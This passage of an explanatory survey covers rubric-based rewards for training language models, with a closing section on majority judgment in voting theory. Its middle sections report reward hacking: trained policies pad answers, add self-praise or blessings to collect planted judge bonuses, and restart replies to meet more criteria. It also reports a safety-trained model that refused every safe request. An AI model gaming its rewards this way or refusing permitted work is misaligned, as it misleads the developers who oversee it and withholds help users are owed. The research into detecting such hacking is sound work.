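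The labels had less effect than the worked example might suggest. In another experiment on HealthBench, policies scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without the labels. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. However, HealthBench also adds up points for separate criteria, so a policy that made up for a serious omission with several minor merits would lose little on this test. The results therefore don't show that the trade-off is harmless.

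Implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights are brittle but easier to interpret, and they leave the choice between the two to whoever uses the method.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

*Rubrics as Rewards* set the weights first, and these determined the order of the answers. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) first wrote down which kinds of answer should rank above which, then looked for weights that reproduced that order.

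Researchers at OpenAI wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They had found it hard to control how human annotators compared answers. For instance, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. The first model trained on the human safety data refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few examples of annotators ranking such refusals low. The researchers had to correct the data before using it as a baseline.

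Their own method starts with propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". Rules then sort combinations of propositions into classes. For a request that the model should refuse, an ideal answer apologises briefly and declines, a judgmental refusal is less good, and an answer with the forbidden content is unacceptable. For a safe request, refusing is unacceptable.

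A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The total reward adds these probabilities, and the probabilities of the classes, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here φᵢ is one of the probabilities and wᵢ is its weight, which may be negative. To find the weights, the researchers used a model to write four answers to each of 6,700 prompts. For a request to refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. They then minimised the following loss over pairs in which one answer should outrank the other:

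max(0, 1 + R(x, worse) − R(x, better))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. For Answers P and Q, with the Important and Optional weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 and no helpfulness score, minimizing the loss would raise the Essential weight to at least 2.0. In the full method, the weights also have to outweigh the helpfulness model's score, which may be high for a detailed answer to a dangerous request. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to adjust the grader's prompts.

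Researchers from the team then evaluated the trained models without knowing which model had written each answer:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with rule-based rewards avoided most of the unnecessary refusals but made the model somewhat less safe than training with human data. The difference in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. By one automatic measure, 96.0% of answers were safe after training with rule-based rewards and 99.8% after training with human data. Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model on a combined score that weights safety and not refusing equally. A developer who cared much more about avoiding unsafe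 answers than unnecessary refusals could reasonably choose the model trained with human data.

The method suits refusals because the same few rankings cover thousands of requests. If a rubric had different criteria for every medical question, each question would need a new ranking. The method also depends on a capable grader. On the labelled answers, the largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the next largest.

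### Finding criteria that separate good answers from bad

Better weights can't help if the rubric lacks the right criteria. A reference answer shows what a good reply contains, but little about how replies usually go wrong. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds its rubrics from failures. Four models of different sizes wrote answers to each instruction, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, listed the ways an answer could fail. It turned these into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), and used it to make checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat.

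The same large model then judged new answers. For each criterion it produced 25 grades from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged to reduce random variation. Language models are unreliable at checking things like whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, so for such criteria the model also wrote a short program. Each of these criteria was scored as the average of the program's result and the judge's grade.

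RLCF used these scores to compare answers rather than directly as rewards. The policy wrote two answers to each instruction, and the one with the higher weighted average was marked as preferred. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion, then trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Every checklist also required the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone, because policies in early trials had sometimes written an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

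The most useful comparison is between training with the judge and checklists and training with the same judge alone. On InFoBench, which tests whether answers meet detailed requirements, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.1. Training with the judge alone lowered this to 76.1, and training with both raised it to 84.1. RLCF also improved the model on the other four benchmarks. The paper's title overstates its results, however, because Skywork, a conventional reward model, beat RLCF by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

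Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, instead gave a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and asked it for criteria that would explain the preference. In one example, the prompt asked for "I was delighted to hear from you" to be rewritten in the negative. The preferred answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you". The model wrote a hard rule, that the answer must put the sentence in the negative, and a principle, that it must otherwise keep the original meaning. Both answers follow the rule, so only the principle separates them. A model that had seen only the prompt might have written only the rule.

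The researchers kept a rubric only if the same model picked the preferred answer when given that rubric. This removes rubrics that don't fit the data, but it doesn't check whether a rubric gives the actual reason for the preference. If people had preferred an answer because it was longer, a rubric that rewarded thorough detail would still pass. For the medical and scientific prompts, two existing reward models chose the preferred answers, so those rubrics explain the reward models' choices rather than people's.

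Liu and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics from prompts alone and another to pick the better of two answers using the rubric. When they used these models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 when ArmoRM picked the better answers. The new method scored slightly higher than RLCF on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions (79.5 to 78.6), and slightly lower on InFoBench (83.0 to 84.1). Its judge only compares answers, and the researchers describe absolute scoring as an open problem for their method.

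*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also learns rubrics from preferences, for reports that take extensive research. One of its rubrics, for a report on common network failures, has Key, Important and Optional criteria much like those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and separate Error criteria for faults such as incorrect technical explanations.

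### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can become less useful as the policy improves. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. New kinds of answer may also have strengths or faults that nobody anticipated. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore let the rubric change as they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers, then write long answers with citations.

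For each question, a language model first searched the web and used the results to write an initial rubric, which stayed in use throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read the policy's latest answers and the existing criteria, then proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that appeared in an answer but not yet in the rubric. Others penalised faults, such as copying passages word for word from sources to make the citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward was a weighted sum of these scores, in which the criteria for faults had negative weights.

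To keep the rubric short, the researchers dropped any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same, ranked the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and kept those at the top. This selects criteria that tell the current answers apart, whether or not they are important. If a fraction p of the answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when half of them do. With 16 answers, a criterion that splits them evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that catches a dangerous error in a single answer has 0.24 and would be among the first dropped. The permanent initial criteria offer some protection if they cover the error.

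Both the starting rubric and later changes to it affected the results. Shao and colleagues started with a model that averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks and tested three kinds of fixed rubric for training it. A general rubric for all questions brought the average to 54.8, raising the score on one benchmark by 7 points and lowering the other three. Rubrics written from a model's own knowledge brought it to 55.6, and those written after a web search brought it to 56.7. In a longer experiment, training with rubrics that changed along the way beat training with the fixed search-based ones by up to 2 points, and the gap grew over time. The final model averaged 65.6, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning and about level with OpenAI Deep Research at 64.9.

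Training improved the policy even without a much stronger model to write the rubrics and judge the answers. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu was built from, did both jobs, 1,000 training steps raised the average by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models did them.

A changing rubric also means that rewards from different stages of training are not comparable. An answer that scores 0.7 late in training may be much better than one that scored 0.7 at the start, or may have met different criteria. GRPO is unaffected because it compares only answers written at the same step. Shan and Shao see a larger risk in letting the rubric and the policy shape each other, because the criteria can drift from what the developer originally wanted.

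### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Weighted sums also produce many ties. Answers P and Q met different criteria but got the same reward, so GRPO treated them equally. During training, some methods increase the weight of criteria on which the current answers differ. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a method called Rubric Response Theory, which treats a rubric as an exam and its criteria as questions.

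Item response theory is a branch of educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability from which questions the pupil got right, and not just how many. In Rubric Response Theory, the probability that an answer meets criterion j is

P(criterion j met) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where z is the answer's overall quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The criterion's difficulty, bⱼ, is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it. Its discrimination, aⱼ, sets how sharply the chance rises with quality. The method assumes that qualities follow a bell curve centred on 0 and finds the z that best fits both this assumption and the full set of verdicts. That z becomes the reward.

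Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. They have equal weights and a discrimination of 1, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. The method separates answers that a sum would leave tied:

| Easy | Medium | Hard | Weighted sum | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| met | met | missed | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| missed | met | met | 0.67 | 0.25 |
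| missed | missed | met | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| met | missed | missed | 0.33 | −0.34 |

Among the answers that met two criteria, the one that missed the easy criterion gets the lower reward, because a good answer would rarely miss it. Among those that met only one, the answer that met the hard criterion gets the higher reward, because a poor answer would rarely meet it.

A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and the prompt. The researchers updated the network throughout training, since a criterion becomes easier to meet as the policy improves. The estimates can also save work by letting the judge start with the criteria that are most informative about the current answers and skip those that nearly all the answers are sure to meet or miss.

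Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On average, policies trained with the new reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than those trained with the weighted sum. On the hardest medical and scientific criteria, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 points. With half as many criteria to judge, the new method came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging. The researchers ran each kind of training once, so part of the 1.7-point difference could be luck. The measure also counts every criterion equally, while the weighted sum trained its policy mainly to meet the criteria with large weights.

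Rubric Response Theory breaks ties, but minor merits can still outweigh a major fault. Its reward ignores the rubric's weights and depends on how informative each verdict is about quality, which may not match the criterion's importance. If answers with the correct bicarbonate dose were no better than the others on the remaining criteria, the method would learn a low discrimination for the dose criterion, which would then count for little even though the rubric marks it Essential.

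The method also assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet each criterion. This is plausible for a medical rubric made up of facts and reasoning steps, but less so for a rubric that values both completeness and brevity, as in the conflicts Pan and colleagues gave their judges. An answer that improves on one may get worse on the other, and a single number for quality can't represent both changes.

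### Rubric rewards in released models

Developers have published less about the rubrics behind their own models than researchers have about experimental ones. Shan and Shao say that the use of rubrics in commercial models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5 is only partially documented. They also list Step-Audio-R1.5, an audio model whose criteria concern how its replies sound.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's own report, describes a policy that also acts as the judge. Training improves its answering and its grading together, so the judge can use the same reasoning skills as the policy. According to the report, this makes the scores more robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. DR Tulu's results with Qwen3-8B support the idea that a model can learn from a judge no stronger than itself. One risk is that a model that doesn't know a fact can't include it in an answer or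 notice, when grading, that it is missing.

DeepSeek's final model does not learn all its skills directly from rewards. The developer first trained more than ten expert models, each for a domain such as mathematics or coding, with a combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single model then learned to imitate them by minimising

Σᵢ wᵢ · D(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the final model, πᵢ is expert i, and D measures how far apart their probabilities for the next word are, on text that the final model has written itself. The weight wᵢ usually reflects how important the developer considers that expert. The final model therefore picks up an expert's habits without seeing the rewards that produced them, including any habit that the expert learned only because its judge liked it.

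## What goes wrong when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

Suppose a user asks how to store leftover rice, and the rubric has two criteria. The first is that the answer says to refrigerate the rice within an hour and eat it within a day. The second is that it explains that bacteria grow in warm rice. One answer explains the bacteria and gives the one-hour limit but not the one-day limit. A judge that gives it full marks has made a mistake. Another answer meets both criteria, then adds that thorough reheating makes even week-old rice safe. This is false, because some bacteria leave a heat-resistant toxin in rice. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly will still give this answer full marks, because no criterion covers reheating.

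Mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric can both lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the improvement the developer wanted. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training makes any answer that scores well more likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately. To find the judge's mistakes, the paper compared its verdicts with those of stronger judges using the same rubrics. To find gaps in the rubrics, it compared strong judges that were given the rubric with strong judges that weren't.

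### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of models from three different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers for evaluation only. On answers from the original model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

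Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The scores also diverged, which suggests that the rising share of false credit did not just reflect real improvements running out. The medical scores given by GPT-4o-mini kept climbing, while those given by the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% and ended at 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong judge peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in false credit under the weak judge.

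Across all four runs, the training judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into three groups:

| Mistake | Share | What it would look like for the rice question |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer mentions the hour but not the day |
| Implicit content counted as explicit | 34.6% | The answer says to chill rice quickly "to be safe", and the judge infers the point about bacteria |
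| Loose match | 29.4% | The answer discusses kitchen hygiene in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. The most common mistake was accepting a criterion when only part of it was met, even though the grading prompt told both judges to reject it in that case. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should prevent many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a judge from accepting vague statements. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls accepting vague statements "vacuous credit" and points out that, under GRPO, it can give an answer that leaves out a required action as large an advantage as one that includes it.

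The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science, on answers from older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passed and failed criteria. The panel members scored between 79 and 82, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel did, and some of its supposed mistakes may be ordinary disagreements between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, so the evidence that its mistakes are real is stronger.

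Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and compared the probability of each answer y with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average per token of [ log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric) ]

This self-internalization gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. That is a demanding target, since before any training the model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts with the rubric and 0.25 without it.

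The gap's correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91 in every run. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around when the panel's score peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's score showed no sign that training should stop. Using the gap to decide when to stop had only a modest benefit, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when that judge's score was highest left the panel's score between 0.5 and 1.8 points out of 100 below its peak, and stopping when the gap was smallest left it at most 0.1 below.

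### Planting a bias in the judge

A judge in ordinary training may have many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment, CHERRL, with a known fault. One judge applies the rubric as usual, and another checks only for an irrelevant feature. The reward is

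(score from the rubric) + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases that bless the user, and praise for the answer itself.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following prompts and on medical prompts, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They counted hacking as having started once both the bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds. In the medical runs, it started at step 68 for blessings, 91 for particular words and 460 for self-praise. In the instruction-following runs, it started at step 116 for particular words, 301 for layout and 478 for self-praise.

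Features that had accompanied good answers early in training tended to take over sooner. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only a little over half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. For blessings and particular words, the odds were about equal. The pattern could arise because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever comes with them. But there were only six runs, and the model would also take longer to find a feature it rarely produces. The researchers suspect that two runs showed no hacking because the model rarely produced the relevant feature.

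Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. A general benchmark might not have revealed this damage. On Arena Hard, the model trained on instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the one trained without a bonus.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent to identify when hacking began from training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early answers with late ones, it placed the start within 20 steps of the reference on average, though it was 82 steps late for the layout bias. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so the false alarm rate couldn't be measured.

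A model learns to exploit a rubric more easily if the same trick raises its reward at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. In their science runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary training led to template-like answers that ran up to the length limit, and a stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. The stronger judge used the same kind of rubric, so this test couldn't detect faults that the rubrics didn't cover.

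### Better scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults in the medical run with the strong judge. For each of 500 prompts, they gave the panel one answer from the original model and one from the trained model. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't see them.

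Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger training judge reduced the problem. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model. The self-internalization gap kept closing in both strong-judge runs, so it did not reveal the decline. It measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, whether or not the rubric is adequate.

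The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style. Under 9% was on criteria that forbid something or require the whole answer to be correct. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Advice to see a doctor and similar safety statements increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

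Checklists tend to miss faults because their authors can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. The widely recommended fix for unreliable judging, making each criterion specific, can add to this bias. In its instructions for writing rubrics, *Chasing the Tail* rejects "the response must be accurate" as vague, but also warns against a rubric made up entirely of items like "the response mentions A". *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar warning and asks for criteria on how the parts of an answer connect. Checking that an answer gives the one-day limit for rice is much easier than checking that it says nothing false, so choosing criteria that a judge can apply reliably may leave more faults outside the rubric.

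### Should we trust the judges without a rubric?

Judges without a rubric can notice the false claim about reheating, which gives them an advantage in finding omissions. They still had written criteria, because their prompt defined the first five qualities in the table. Padding lowers the score on two of these, conciseness and relevance. The judges also had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter one with none.

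As answers to the same prompt met more presence criteria during training, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The trained model's lower score for factual correctness may therefore come mostly from making more claims. The number of false claims still matters, because a patient could act on any of them. But a reader who wanted thorough coverage might accept a few more errors to get many more useful facts.

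A different judge prompt might also have changed the result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several policies with the prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues and with one from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. One policy beat its original model in 20.7% of comparisons with the first prompt and 88.6% with the second. They reported no results with the second prompt for policies trained with the ordinary rubric reward, so it's unclear how those policies would compare with the original model under that prompt.

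On HealthBench questions, the same medical policy lost by a smaller margin. Among the 718 prompts with a clear winner both with and without the rubric, judges without it preferred the original model on 57%. A likely reason for the smaller margin is that the answers grew less in length, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that explanation is less likely because these judges never saw the rubrics. The experts had checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but nobody asked people which whole answers they preferred. The panel's preference for the original model is good evidence that the rubrics missed something, but the size of its majority partly reflects how much the prompt penalised length.

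Training on a rubric can make some answers worse by almost any standard. Ryu and colleagues trained the same original model with the ordinary rubric reward and a different judge. The trained model's medical answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and it won only 3.1% of comparisons with the original. When asked whether allergies can cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then started answering again, more than once. Each repetition was another chance to meet a criterion, and the reward didn't penalise repetition.

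Adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, raised the win rate only to 4.3%. An answer fails each of these criteria only once, so after the first false claim another costs nothing. Ryu and colleagues instead had a model divide each answer into sentences and mark which were both necessary and correct. If P is the proportion of such sentences and R is the share of the rubric's weight that the answer earns, the simplest version of their reward is

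2PR / (P + R)

Under this reward, an answer gets 0.40 if it meets the whole rubric but only a quarter of its sentences are necessary and correct. An answer that earns 80% of the rubric's weight gets 0.89 if all its sentences are necessary and correct. Training with this reward produced answers of 3,533 characters that earned 32.5% of the weight on average, compared with 35.7% under the ordinary reward. The resulting model beat the original in 68.0% of comparisons with the first judge prompt and 84.8% with the second. However, the reward depends on the rubric to determine which sentences are necessary, so it would also discourage useful sentences that the rubric's author hadn't thought of.

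### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Policies often improve at first and get worse only with further training, a pattern called over-optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace it to rewards that can't tell excellent answers from merely good ones. Their argument starts from the policy that best balances reward against drift from the original model π₀:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

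The exponential gives most of the probability to answers with the highest rewards. Suppose the original model's answers have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. The new policy takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth and under 1% from the bottom half. If the rewards rank every answer correctly, the new policy beats a random answer from the original model 90% of the time. Reversing the ranking within the worse half of answers lowers this win rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but reversing it within the better half lowers it to about 60%.

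The quality of the highest-scoring answers therefore matters most. The worst error is to give a top score to a bad answer, like the cough reply that kept starting again. The paper's method focuses on a subtler error, giving two strong answers the same score when one is better. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. After a pool of answers is scored with the rubric, GPT-4.1 looks for differences between the top two and turns them into new or sharper criteria. Repeating this process leads to comparisons between progressively better answers.

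Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics refined to different degrees. The table gives the results for medicine, along with how often each kind of rubric picked the better of two strong answers in a separate test on 1,000 training prompts:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench | Better answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
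| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% |
| One pair from an excellent model | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| Four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% |
| Four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% |

The last column counts ties as wrong, so figures below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than chance. In longer runs, policies trained with unrefined rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer before they also declined.

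Excellent answers were clearly better material for refinement than good ones. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker, because answers from varied models improved the policy while slightly lowering the rubrics' accuracy on strong pairs. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the wins. This was deliberate, so that differences in preference between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't affect the comparison, but it means the win rates measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check, although it also adds up points from a rubric.

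The method mainly addresses gaps in the rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied although only one called for urgent imaging, and the refined rubric required it. The method doesn't correct a judge that gives credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, though some refinements split up complex criteria or replace vague wording, which should make mistakes less likely.

It also doesn't remove the bias towards listing content. The most common refinement, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification. New penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6% and came more often from the weaker model's answers. Comparing strong models' answers won't reveal the faults that a policy develops as it is trained to increase its reward, such as signing off and starting again, because those answers are unlikely to contain them.

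Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, look for such faults directly. A language model writes a bad answer that passes the current rubric, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. In separate steps, the same model checks that the fault is real and revises the rubric to catch it. They also tested the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* on AlpacaEval 2.0, which can correct win rates for length. With those rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate rose from 27.7% to 40.0% without the correction, but only from 28.9% to 31.9% with it. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained about 7 points either way. Rubrics repaired with bad answers did slightly better, bringing the larger model to 33.6% after the correction, but most of its uncorrected gain also disappeared.

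## What does voting theory gain from a common language of grades?

When several people grade the same answer, someone has to combine their grades. Elections raise the same problem, and mathematicians have studied it there since the eighteenth century. In most of this work, each voter ranks the options from best to worst, and a rule turns the rankings into a winner or a collective ranking. Majority judgment, a voting method invented by the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, uses grades instead. They argue that grades avoid the best-known problem with rankings, provided that all voters mean the same thing by each grade.

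### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule must produce a collective ranking from any set of voters' rankings. If every voter ranks X above Y, the collective ranking must too. No single voter may dictate the result. The collective order of X and Y must depend only on how each voter orders those two.

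*Electoral reform* (Laraki, 2022) gives an equivalent version about winners. If a rule uses rankings, treats voters equally and always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first, then removing a losing candidate can change the winner.

Three graders who rank three answers are enough to show the difficulty:

| Grader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
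| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Suppose a rule picks A. If someone then withdraws B, which had lost, C beats A by two votes to one. If the rule picks B or C instead, withdrawing one of the losers changes the winner in the same way.

Real elections have a similar problem. *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) gives the US presidential election of 2000 as an example. In Florida, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Nader had no chance of winning, but if most of his voters would otherwise have chosen Gore, his candidacy decided who became president.

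### Majority judgment

Under majority judgment, voters give every candidate a grade in words. In an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election, voters were asked to judge "in conscience" what kind of president each candidate would be, using six grades: Excellent, Very good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and To reject. A candidate's final grade is the median, the middle grade when all the grades are put in order, so at least half the voters think the candidate deserves that grade or better and at least half think that grade or worse. The candidate with the highest median wins.

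With many voters and only six grades, candidates often share a median. Each of them has some voters who gave a higher grade and some who gave a lower one, so two tied candidates have four such groups between them. The largest group decides. If it wanted a higher grade for its candidate, that candidate ranks ahead, and if it wanted a lower one, that candidate ranks behind. In the 2007 experiment, which took place in three voting precincts of Orsay, a town near Paris, the three leading candidates all had a median of Good:

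| Candidate | Grades above Good | Grades below Good | Official vote in the same precincts |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Bayrou | 44.3% | 30.6% | 25.5% |
| Ségolène Royal | 39.4% | 41.5% | 29.9% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 38.9% | 46.9% | 29.0% |

Between Bayrou and Royal, the largest group is the 44.3% who thought Bayrou better than Good, so he ranks first. Between Royal and Sarkozy, the largest is the 46.9% who thought Sarkozy worse than Good, so he ranks third. The official vote, in which each person named one candidate, put Bayrou third. A more detailed rule for smaller electorates leaves two candidates tied only if they received exactly the same grades.

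Adding an option can't change the order of two others, because each option's median depends only on its own grades. If answer A has a median of Good and answer B has a median of Fair, A stays ahead of B whatever grades a new answer C receives, even if C wins. The tie-break has the same property, since it uses only the grades of the two options it compares.

This argument requires absolute grades, because the medians can change if reading a brilliant answer C makes graders think less of A. As described earlier, people who saw two answers side by side often ordered them differently from people who graded them separately, and voters on Chatbot Arena grew harsher as models improved. Balinski and Laraki try to prevent this by asking voters about merit rather than satisfaction. Many left-wing voters in 2002 were delighted to see Jacques Chirac crush the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen, although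 they disliked Chirac. Their satisfaction depended on his opponent, but they could have graded him Acceptable against anyone. The wording of the question matters, since in a March 2007 poll 60% of respondents said that Bayrou would be a good president, but only 33% personally wished him to win.

### Why the median and not the mean

Averaging the grades would also keep a third option from changing the order of two others. Balinski and Laraki prefer the median because a grade in words has a place in an order but no numerical value. Suppose five graders judge two answers, and a developer codes Poor, Fair, Good, Very good and Excellent as 1 to 5:

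| Answer | Grades | Mean with Excellent = 5 | Mean with Excellent = 6 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good, Good, Good, Good, Good | 3.0 | 3.0 | Good |
| B | Excellent, Excellent, Fair, Fair, Poor | 3.0 | 3.4 | Fair |

The means tie under the first coding, and B wins under the second. Nothing in the graders' words shows which coding is right. A wins on the median under any coding that keeps the grades in order. As Laraki puts it, averaging needs an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in merit, while the median needs only an ordinal one.

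Using the median also means that an answer's final grade is Good whenever more than half the graders call it Good. The mean would still depend on how high or low the other grades are.

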